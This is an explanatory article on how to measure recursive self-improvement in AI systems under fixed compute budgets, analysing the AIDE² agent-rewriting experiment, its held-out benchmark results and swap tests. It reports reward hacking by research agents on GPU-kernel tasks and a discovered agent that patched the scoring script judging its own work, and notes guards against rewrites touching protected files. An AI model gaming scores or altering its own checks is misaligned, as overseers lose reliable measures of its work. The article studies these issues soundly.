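# Measuring recursive self-improvement in AI systems under fixed compute budgets

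## What is recursive self-improvement, and what must be held fixed to measure it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the system or procedure that makes the next improvements. A chess program that gets stronger by playing more games is not improving recursively if the same training routine produces every new version. The improvement would be recursive if the program also rewrote the routine, and the new routine produced stronger programs that were better at rewriting routines. The difference matters because improvement might accelerate on its own only if the system keeps getting better at making improvements.

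Recursive self-improvement is hard to measure because AI developers spend more on computing each year, and more computing makes their systems better whether or not any recursive improvement is happening. Researchers who want to measure the recursive part have to hold some of that spending fixed, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which spending to fix.

### From Good's machine to today's uses

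In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and plausibly coined it, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They don't accept that an explosion would necessarily follow, because progress could slow even while machines designed better successors, if each new idea was harder to find than the last or the work had to wait for chips or data.

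People now use "recursive self-improvement" for processes of very different scales. On a small scale, an agent rewrites its own harness, the code around a language model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², in which the underlying language model never changes. On a larger scale, a model helps train its successor by writing training code or running experiments, so each cycle takes a whole training run. On a still larger scale, a company's researchers use its models every day. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process at this last scale, with a delay between a gain in ability and the faster research that results.

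Definitions differ in strictness too. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND apply it to AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. A company can therefore be practising recursive self-improvement under RAND's definition but not under Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest usage would cover almost any technology in human history.

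The improver is the agent or procedure that proposes and selects changes to how a system learns. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use the example of a robot that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data improves the robot. The rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct is part of the learning procedure, and whoever or whatever revises that rule is the improver. An improver that never changes can keep producing better procedures, and through them better robots, without any recursion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar distinction that Roman Yampolskiy drew in 2015: "weak" self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, while "strong" self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system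 has convincingly reached the strong kind.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Arguments over whether AI is "taking off" often fail to distinguish the level of ability, the rate at which it rises, and the change in that rate. Anthropic gives figures for all three, measuring ability by the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The level was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The rate was one doubling roughly every four months, up from an earlier trend of one every seven months.

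A high level of capability is not evidence that the rate of improvement is rising. Anthropic's milestones go from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. They doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, so progress slowed on these models alone. Three models are far too few to overturn a longer trend, but a reader who looked only at the jump from minutes to hours would miss the slowdown.

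Acceleration also bears on recursion only if it has the right kind of cause. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can speed up AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The condition on inputs is easy to omit, and a small example shows what goes wrong without it.

Suppose a developer trains one model a year, always by the same methods, and the score on some test rises by 5 points each time the training budget doubles. The first model costs $1 million to train and scores 40. The budget doubles once a year for three years. Then investors provide more money, and it doubles twice a year.

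| Year | Training budget | Score | Score of the same methods on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | $2 million | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | $4 million | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | $8 million | 55 | 40 |
| 4 | $32 million | 65 | 40 |
| 5 | $128 million | 75 | 40 |
| 6 | $512 million | 85 | 40 |

The yearly gain doubles from 5 points to 10, although only spending has changed. If the developer also gave its staff an AI coding assistant in year 4, an outsider who plotted score against date could wrongly attribute the faster progress to recursive self-improvement. The error is visible in the last column, which stays at 40 throughout, and in the spending. The 10 points gained in year 4 took an extra $24 million, and the 10 points gained in year 6 took an extra $384 million.

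Real budgets don't grow at a steady pace either. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026, and more revenue means more money for compute. If compute spending followed revenue exactly, which it need not, the imaginary developer above would go from about 8 points a year to 15 without any new ideas. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth did.

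In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines "positive recursive gain" as a system helping to build a successor that is better at making further improvements, meaning that the successor can make a similar-sized improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of successors. Progress over calendar time, however, can accelerate even while every improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the total work grows fast enough. Conversely, a developer with real recursive gains but a shrinking budget might appear to be making no progress.

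### Which compute, and which budget?

AI developers use training compute to train the final model, experiment compute to try out research ideas, and inference compute to run trained models, either for customers or for their own research agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat these separately in their model because more training compute raises a model's ability directly, whereas experiment compute and inference compute used for research help to find better algorithms.

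A developer can hold one kind of compute fixed while using more of another. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there went from spending close to nothing per day on coding agents in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. A laboratory could keep its training runs the same size and still buy far more machine labour. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent 1.9-fold speed-up it measured at Anthropic. That conclusion covers only training compute, so experiment and inference compute would have to be assessed separately.

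Outsiders rarely have the compute figures needed to measure recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues found that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much compute they give to experiments that AI systems direct. Public test scores are also hard to interpret. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, examined whether scores had begun to rise faster. Across three measures, the best fit gave "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. But in the same few months, developers had also started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and any of these changes could have moved the trend.

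The budget can also be divided by stage. The evaluation budget is what one version of a system may use on the test tasks, measured in dollars, tokens, time or computing operations. The improvement budget is what the whole process of finding, testing and selecting new versions may use. Sunehag illustrates the difference with a chess endgame table, a stored list of results for positions with few pieces left. Looking up a position takes almost no work, but building the table takes a great deal. An engine with the table beats the same engine without it at an equal budget per move, but that budget leaves out the work of building the table.

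Suppose a $50,000 search finds an agent that does a task for $8, where the old agent needed $10. At a fixed evaluation budget, the new agent is better. If the cost of the search is included, the new agent saves money only after 25,000 tasks. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reports a similar issue in a small controlled experiment on programs that choose which questions to put to a teacher. After the type of task shifted, a program that kept its earlier revisions had settled an average of 49.7% of possible inputs before it finished learning, compared with 45.5% for a search that restarted from scratch. Lu cautions that the inherited program also carries over earlier computation, so the comparison matches only the programs' online search budgets.

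The term "fixed compute" is ambiguous unless one specifies which compute is fixed. It could mean that every version gets the same $10 per test task, however much compute went into the search for that version. It could also mean that training runs stay the same size, though the laboratory may run ten times as many trial experiments, or that the entire annual compute bill is capped. A rise in the score supports a different conclusion in each case, and only the annual cap supports the claim that progress came with no extra spending on compute.

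A result reported by Anthropic shows why it matters what is held fixed. Two researchers worked for about a week on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, but they ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working ordinary weeks would put in about 80 hours. The agents' result is striking, but the comparison doesn't hold hours fixed.

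The size of the fixed budget matters as well as its kind. An old agent might score 40 at $1 per task and gain 5 points each time the budget doubles, while a new one scores 38 at $1 and gains 7 points per doubling. The new agent looks worse at $1, ties the old one at 45 when the budget is $2, and leads by 59 to 55 at $8. Sunehag makes the same point about chess engines, some of which play better with little computation while others benefit more from a lot.

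Finally, evaluators have to decide what counts toward the budget. If they count only the language model, the harness that writes its prompts and checks its answers could become very elaborate and expensive without using any of the budget. Srikanth and colleagues avoid this by setting a dollar limit per task that covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running the solutions it writes.

### Held-out tasks and the two methods

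A system can learn the test even under a fixed compute budget, so researchers measure improvement on held-out tasks, meaning tasks or data that the improving system neither sees nor is selected on. Selection can inflate a score even if the system never sees the test. Suppose an improver tries a hundred versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best on a secret test. The winner was chosen partly for its luck, so its score on that test overstates its ability. A fair score needs fresh tasks that played no part in the choice.

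To draw an improvement curve, a researcher gives successive versions of a system the same evaluation budget on the same held-out tasks and plots their scores in order. Because the budget per test is fixed, a real rise means that later versions get more out of the same budget. For the imaginary developer above, the equivalent is to retrain each year's model on $1 million, which gives a flat line at 40. The curve doesn't show the resources used to find each version unless the researcher also records the improvement budget. A rise also doesn't prove recursion, since an improver that never changes can produce one.

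A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text or other data, from the model's size, training data or training compute. Researchers train many models at different scales with essentially the same recipe, fit the formula to the results, and use it to estimate how a larger run would perform. The imaginary developer's "5 points per doubling" is a rough version of such a law, with test points in place of loss. The formula holds for the recipe that produced the data. If a later model does clearly better than the formula predicts for its compute, a better recipe is the most obvious explanation, though a lucky run or a poor fit could also explain it.

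## How is an improvement curve made under a fixed budget?

AIDE² improves the harness of an AI research agent, a program that repeatedly edits a given piece of code to raise its score. Srikanth and colleagues published the whole procedure in September 2026, including the dollar limit on each task and the results on tasks not used in the search, so it is a good example of how researchers produce an improvement curve in practice. They all work for Weco AI, a company that sells research agents.

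### The two loops

AIDE² runs one search inside another. In the inner loop, an agent works on a single task, such as training a model to do well on some metric. The agent starts with the task's existing code, then repeatedly proposes an edit, runs the result and reads the score. Each task has a dollar budget that covers the agent's tokens and the cost of running its solutions. When the budget is spent, the agent chooses one solution to submit.

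In the outer loop, another agent edits the inner agent's code:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades.
2. It proposes a rewrite of the incumbent, the version with the best grade so far.
3. The rewritten agent attempts every task in a fixed set, with the same budget per task as all the versions before it.
4. A scoring program tests each solution on private data, and the average of these scores is the agent's grade.
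5. If the grade beats the incumbent's, the rewritten agent becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the outer agent tries again.

The formula for the grade is a plain average:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

Here a is the inner agent, T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution the agent submitted on task t, and rₜ is that solution's score on private data. An agent with private scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks gets a grade of 0.7. The score from a single attempt depends a lot on luck, so the researchers ran each task several times and averaged the results.

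The tasks came from three families. In machine-learning engineering, the agent has to train a model. The heuristic algorithm tasks resemble programming contests in which a better method can keep raising the score. In harness engineering, the agent improves the prompts, memory and feedback of another AI agent. The researchers wanted a varied set because a trick that helps on only one kind of task raises the average only a little.

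The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a pared-down version of AIDE, an older Weco AI agent for machine-learning work whose open-source version is *AIDE ML*. AIDE₀ builds a tree of solutions by drafting new approaches, debugging broken ones and improving promising ones. It always builds on the solution with the highest score.

Each loop kept the same language model throughout, so the gains can't have come from switching to a newer one. The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model that did as well as more expensive ones on these tasks at these budgets. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model that the researchers could afford because proposing a rewrite costs far less than testing one.

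The outer agent's harness was Weco's own commercial research agent, the product of two years of human engineering. It stayed the same for the whole main run, which affects whether that run can be called recursive. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends distinguishing a better program from a change to the agent that discovers programs. AIDE² adds a further level, because its outer agent changes the agent that discovers programs. The main run therefore shows an unchanging improver, the outer agent, producing better research agents. The researchers tried a discovered agent as the improver only in a separate "ignition test", which was inconclusive.

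### Why the agent never sees its grade

A public score, which the inner agent can see, guides its search. The agent can raise this score in useless ways. For example, it might tune a model to quirks of the visible data and make it worse on other data. The private score comes from data the agent can't see, so a solution that only suits the visible data should score poorly.

Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that lost to the incumbent on the private grade had beaten it on the public score. A loop that selected on public scores would have preferred those rewrites. Private grades are noisy too, so some of the rejections were probably mistakes, but it's unlikely that all of them were.

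However, the private data weren't truly held out, because the outer agent read the grades and the loop selected on them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore don't treat the rising grade as evidence that the gains carry over to other tasks.

Without a fixed budget, the outer agent could also probably raise the grade just by writing a version that makes ten times as many attempts. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a similar loop with a looser rule on cost. The loop accepts a rewrite if scores on two sets of tasks fall by no more than 0.03, a margin for noise, and the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current one. Three accepted rewrites in a row could therefore more than triple the cost. Getting a fixed-budget curve from that system would require retesting all its versions, spending the same amount on each.

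### The eight-day run

The main run took eight days and produced 100 nodes: the starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites beat the incumbent, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that Weco's own product, a human-engineered agent, scored on the same tasks. Some of the other rewrites had bugs and got no grade, and one early candidate scored only 0.565.

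The researchers repeated the procedure twice, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites. This suggests that the loop can find improvements repeatedly, but that accepting seven is a good result for it.

Srikanth and colleagues describe the main run as "a sustained trend of improvements". This fairly describes the level, which kept rising until step 85, but improvements became less frequent. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 50 nodes, about one every ten steps. The remaining 50 nodes produced two, one every 25 steps, and no rewrite beat the incumbent in the last 14 nodes.

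Seven accepted rewrites are too few to prove a slowdown. If each had been equally likely to fall in either half of the run, five or more would have landed in the first half nearly one time in four. The count also doesn't measure the size of each gain, and a few large gains could make up for many small ones. Still, acceleration would mean improvements arriving faster or getting bigger, and the timing of these seven suggests a slowdown, if anything.

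AIDE² fixed the evaluation budget by giving every working rewrite the same money for the same tasks. Because this testing was the main expense, the number of steps is a rough measure of the improvement budget. But the researchers limited the number of proposals, not the total cost of the search. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving systems, fixes the improvement budget itself. It gives a research agent one total budget and charges everything to it, including generating data, training candidates and evaluating them. The agent can check its balance at any time, and when the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops.

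### Results on tasks outside the run

To see whether the gains carried over, the researchers tested four agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85. Each seed is an independent attempt at a task, and the figure after each ± is one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seeds per task | Main limit per attempt | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-engineered agent |
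|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 | 10 | $5 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 | 3 | $5 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 | 3 | $15 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | 18 | 3 | 100 steps | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and the score is a contest performance rating. MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and the score is a percentile. FML-Bench measures improvement on realistic research code. These three benchmarks resemble the tasks used in the run but don't include any of them. WeatherBench 2 is less similar, because the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Its score is the gain in forecasting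 skill over the model they started with.

Both discovered agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, which is strong evidence that the search found something more general than tricks for its own tasks. AIDE₈₅, the later agent, has the top score on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, but AIDE₄₇ does on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. This split is unsurprising because the loop selected on an average over mixed tasks, and a rewrite can raise that average while making the agent slightly worse at some kinds of work.

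On properly held-out tasks, the improvement curve has only three points, and on three of the four benchmarks it rises and then flattens. From AIDE₀ to AIDE₄₇, all four scores rose substantially. From AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅, the ALE-Bench score rose by another 77 points, but the other three changed too little to distinguish from chance. The second interval took 38 proposals, not far short of the 47 in the first.

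The comparison with the human-engineered agent is less one-sided than the headline of eight days against two years suggests. On FML-Bench the two are level. On MLE-Bench AIDE₈₅ leads by 0.014, roughly one standard error of the difference, although AIDE₄₇ has a more convincing lead. The clearest win is on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent scores slightly below even AIDE₀ on that benchmark, so it is a weak baseline there.

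WeatherBench 2 is a single task, and each agent attempted it three times. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the weather model on every attempt, while AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent found something comparable on at most one attempt. The discovered agents look much more reliable on this problem, but it is unknown whether they would be more reliable on other scientific problems, since this was the only one tested.

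The human-engineered agent is clearly competitive, but it may not be the best available. On FML-Bench it scores above six other agents, including Weco's original AIDE, though the margins among the leaders are small compared with the variation between attempts. Srikanth and colleagues also left out AdaptiveSearch, the agent that FML-Bench's creators introduced with the benchmark, because they said they wanted agents developed independently of it.

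The discovered harness also works with models that were not used in the search. AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ were each tested with three models and $20 per attempt. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE₈₅, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in AIDE₀, so a better harness helped more than a better model in that case. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the two harnesses scored within one standard error of each other with Fable 5.

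### What changed in the agent

AIDE₈₅ searches differently from AIDE₀, which always builds on its highest-scoring solution. Nearly everything AIDE₀ tries can therefore descend from one early draft. If that draft was a poor idea that happened to score well at first, AIDE₀ spends most of its budget refining it.

AIDE₈₅ instead labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and solutions inherit the label of the draft they came from. On 70% of steps, it chooses a strategy by the standard UCB1 rule, which adds a bonus to each strategy's average result. The bonus is larger for strategies the agent has tried less often, so it eventually returns to neglected ones. On the other 30%, it picks a strategy at random, with better odds for those that have produced high scores. It then expands the best solution with the chosen label.

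Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes the best solution overall and tries to improve it with a different strategy. This helps when a line of work has stalled, because starting from scratch would discard a good solution and refining it in the same way would bring smaller and smaller gains.

The other big change is to the prompts. AIDE₀ puts the code and output of every earlier solution into each new drafting or improvement prompt, so its prompts grow as the search goes on. AIDE₈₅ instead uses a short summary of the original code and some recent solutions. If at least 15% of its solutions have had bugs, it also includes up to three recurring error messages as a warning. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were typically 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench, over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2 and about 50 times shorter on the other two benchmarks.

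Developers pay for language models by the token, so an agent with shorter prompts gets more chances to find a good solution on the same budget, even if its individual ideas are no better. Imagine that each step costs 2 cents, plus 0.1 cents for every earlier solution in the prompt. With $5, an agent that includes its full history can afford 82 steps, and the last of them costs just over 10 cents. An agent that never includes more than five solutions pays at most 2.5 cents a step and can afford 200. With $10, the full-history agent can afford only 123 steps, and the other can afford 400.

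FML-Bench's main limit is instead 100 steps, whatever they cost. Shorter prompts don't allow extra steps there, so AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE₀ must come from making better use of each step or from avoiding breakdowns. Five of AIDE₀'s 54 attempts on that benchmark ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's limit. AIDE₈₅ probably also spent less per step, in which case comparing the two at an equal number of steps understates its advantage at an equal cost.

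Weco's engineers had already shortened the prompts in their commercial agent, so that by the end of a run they were 3 to 14 times shorter than AIDE₀'s. The discovered agents' prompts were 2.6 to 5.7 times shorter than the commercial agent's on three benchmarks and 13 to 14 times shorter on WeatherBench 2.

The fixed budget also affected which designs the loop rejected. The outer agent proposed several versions of majority voting, in which the inner agent asks the model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. The best of these scored 0.723, 0.031 below the incumbent at the time. According to the outer agent's analyses, the extra model calls spent money that could have paid for more search. With a larger budget, voting might have been kept. The search more or less found an agent that is good at $5 tasks, and the best design for $500 tasks could be quite different.

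Some accepted changes did nothing useful. AIDE₈₅ has a rule that penalises solutions whose scores are far from those of the other top solutions, to avoid picking one that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed the agent's choice. They admit they don't know which parts of the agent are responsible for its performance and which are leftovers.

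The private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. It's reassuring that the loop made a legitimate repair instead of exploiting the fault. But an agent with the patch can get a higher grade on that task without being any better at research, so some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may come from the repair. The patch also means that a rewrite of the agent could affect how its own work was scored. *Infinity Machine* guards against this by checking that a rewrite leaves a protected set of files unchanged.

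### The fall in reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it with GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. None of the tasks in the main run involved kernels.

Each agent tried to make kernels faster, and the score it saw was the speed of a kernel running by itself. The researchers then tested 38 combinations of kernel and model by putting the kernels into the training code of three real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original by itself but crashed or lost more than half of that speed-up in real training.

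The rate fell from 55% (21 combinations) for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% (12 combinations) for AIDE₈₅. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39% (15 combinations). The drop from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is large, but AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-engineered agent is only three combinations, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

Weco's first announcement, in July 2026, had somewhat different figures. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software consultancy's article on the announcement, and The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) both report a fall from 63% to 34%. Noqta puts the human-engineered agent at 42%. The rate falls in both versions, but AIDE₀'s rate differs between them by 8 percentage points, which is more than AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-engineered agent in the September paper.

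The researchers stress that the loop never explicitly aimed to reduce reward hacking, and they can't say which rewrites lowered the rate. One fairly mundane possible explanation is that AIDE₈₅ reminds the model of the private test in every code-writing prompt and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Another is that, as Noqta argues, selection on hidden scores makes cheating on the visible ones a losing strategy. The loop had been rejecting agents whose solutions looked better than they were, which may be why the surviving agents produced fewer such solutions on a new kind of task.

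The measure also doesn't distinguish cheating from fragile work. A kernel that crashes inside a real model counts as reward hacking even if the agent just wrote a bad kernel. A fall from 55% to 32% is an improvement whether the agent cheated less or wrote better kernels, but it doesn't show that the agent became more honest.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

No independent team appears to have published a replication. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of language-model research, lists the eight-day run among its "empirically documented results", but cites Weco's own paper as the source. The survey leaves open whether such improvement keeps compounding beyond limited benchmarks. The two extra runs by Weco's researchers are some evidence that the main run wasn't a fluke. However, the held-out results all come from agents found in the main run, which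 accepted more rewrites than either of the others.

Weco has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, co-wrote the paper. The company raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025 and sells agents that optimise code, prompts and models, according to the event page for Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026). It also built the starting agent, the improver and the human-engineered opponent, and chose the tasks for the search. The researchers published several results unfavourable to the company, including the inconclusive ignition test, and its commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong. Weco also wrote in its July announcement, as quoted by Noqta, that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

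Weco's product found a better research agent than itself in eight days, but the run doesn't show that a search could have done so without the two years of engineering that came first. The agent that proposed all the rewrites was the product of those two years, and it also used a frontier language model. Popular comparisons of the eight days with the two years, such as The Innermost Loop's description of the run as beating two years of hand-tuning in a hundredth of the time, therefore deserve more suspicion.

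An outside team could rebuild much of the experiment from the published algorithm and the open-source version of AIDE. It would also need Weco's commercial agent for the outer loop, or a substitute that might search better or worse. Cost is another obstacle, since even Weco's researchers found it too expensive to repeat the ignition test more times and test each final agent on the held-out benchmarks.

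## Has the system become better at improving, or only better at its tasks?

In the main AIDE² run, grades rose while the improver stayed the same. The discovered agents did none of the rewriting, so the rising grades don't show whether they also became better at rewriting research agents.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate progress at tasks from progress at improving with a pair of equations. They wrote them for robots, but the equations fit any system that learns from experience:

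xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the system being improved, such as a robot's grasping policy, φ is the improver, and D is the experience available in round t. The first equation describes ordinary learning, in which the improver uses experience to update the system. The second describes changes to the improver itself. If φ never changes, all the progress comes from the first equation.

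A change in φ doesn't by itself show that a system has become better at improving, since the change can also make its improver worse. Han and colleagues therefore grade the evidence on four levels. L0 is adaptation that disappears when the task is reset, and L1 is a lasting gain in ability. At L2, the system revises its own improver and keeps using the revised version. L3 requires evidence that the revised improver produces larger gains than the old one.

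### The swap test

Checking whether each round of improvement brings a bigger gain than the last doesn't work as a test for L3, because the system being improved changes along with the improver.

Suppose an old improver raises a system from 40 points to 50. A new improver then takes over and raises it from 50 to 56 on the same budget. The gain has fallen from 10 points to 6, which makes the new improver look worse, but a 50-point system may simply be harder to improve. The way to find out is to try both improvers on both systems:

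| Starting system | Gain with the old improver | Gain with the new improver |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Scores 50 | 3 | 6 |

The new improver is 3 points better from either starting point. The original run contains only the 10 and the 6, so this difference cannot be calculated from that run alone.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a general version of this point. If each version of the system always comes with the same improver, the records of the runs fit the hypothesis that the improver makes no difference just as well as the hypothesis that it matters a great deal. Repeating the run doesn't help, because every repetition leaves the same cells of the table empty.

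To fill them, researchers can make two copies of one system and give one to the old improver and the other to the new. Both improvers get the same improvement budget, and the researchers score the results on held-out tasks. The quantity they want is the difference in gains:

Δ = g(s, I′) − g(s, I)

Here s is the starting system, I is the old improver, I′ is the new one, and g is the expected gain on held-out tasks for a given improvement budget. Chen and colleagues call this comparison a swap test. For the 50-point system above, Δ is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

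A system can also meet Sunehag's "positive recursive gain" criterion by making a similar improvement with less work. Suppose the budget above was $10,000, and the old improver would need $20,000 to raise the 50-point system by 6 points. The new improver then halves the cost of that improvement. This version of the test can be more informative when a system is close to its ceiling, where a very small difference in score may correspond to a big difference in cost.

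Sunehag also requires that both improvers have the same information about the task. Otherwise, an improver with stored notes on the answers will look efficient without being better at improving.

To compare two improvers fairly, a researcher has to test them on identical starting systems, and equal scores don't guarantee that the systems are identical. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems that both score zero, where any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. A researcher who tested the old improver on the first system and the new improver on the second would find a difference of 0.7 between two equally good improvers.

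For robots, Han and colleagues recommend starting both arms of the experiment with the same policy, memory and normalisation statistics (the constants that put sensor readings on a common scale). Only the parts that belong to the improver, such as its update code and its own memory, should differ. They also propose two forms of the test, one in which both improvers learn from the same recorded experience and one in which each gathers its own. An improver that wins only the second is probably better at choosing what to practise, not at learning from experience.

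### The AIDE² ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test on AIDE₄₇, an agent from the middle of their main run. They called it an ignition test because they hypothesized that research can escape diminishing returns only if the discovered agents are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them.

Both arms began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be rewritten. AIDE₄₇ also did the rewriting in one arm, while Weco's human-engineered agent, which had discovered AIDE₄₇, did it in the other. Each arm consisted of three independent runs of the whole loop, each 50 steps long.

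The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. The average reached its final range after roughly 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and roughly 40 with the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues judged the result inconclusive and claim only that AIDE₄₇ showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

That verdict seems right, though the difference in speed is intriguing. If AIDE₄₇ needs half as many steps to reach the same grade, it meets Sunehag's criterion even though the final grades are level. But a run that reaches its final range at step 20 also improves very little in the next 30, so AIDE₄₇ may be improving faster or may just be getting stuck sooner.

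The final grades may be near a ceiling. The main run finished at 0.778, so three sets of runs with different improvers or starting agents all ended within 0.004 of each other. If this kind of search can't get much above about 0.78 on those tasks and budgets, final grades can't distinguish a good improver from a very good one. A test that stopped at step 20 would probably have put AIDE₄₇ ahead.

The number of seeds is a more basic problem. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two averages is:

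n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here n is the number of runs needed in each arm, δ is the true difference between the improvers, and σ is the standard deviation of final grades across runs in the same arm. With that many runs, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The required number of runs depends heavily on σ, so the table uses three plausible values of σ.

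| True difference in final grade | Runs per arm if σ = 0.005 | Runs per arm if σ = 0.01 | Runs per arm if σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

The rule is a bit optimistic for the smallest samples. With three runs per arm, researchers are likely to detect a true difference only if it is at least about three standard deviations. If σ is 0.01, that is 0.03, or 40% of the main run's total gain over eight days. The ignition test could therefore have detected only a much better improver.

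A better test would take a lot of computing. With σ at 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 32 runs and 1,600 proposed rewrites, which would last more than four months at the pace of the main run if the runs go one after another. Counting the steps needed to reach a set grade, such as 0.775, might require fewer runs, but the researchers would have to choose the grade before seeing the curves.

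Even with more seeds, the final agents would need testing on outside benchmarks, because their final grades come from the same tasks the loop used to select rewrites. The two arms also had equal numbers of steps rather than equal amounts of money, though this probably matters little because proposing rewrites was a small part of the cost.

### Freezing the improver

The papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, two of the best-known self-improving systems, use a different control. They compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed.

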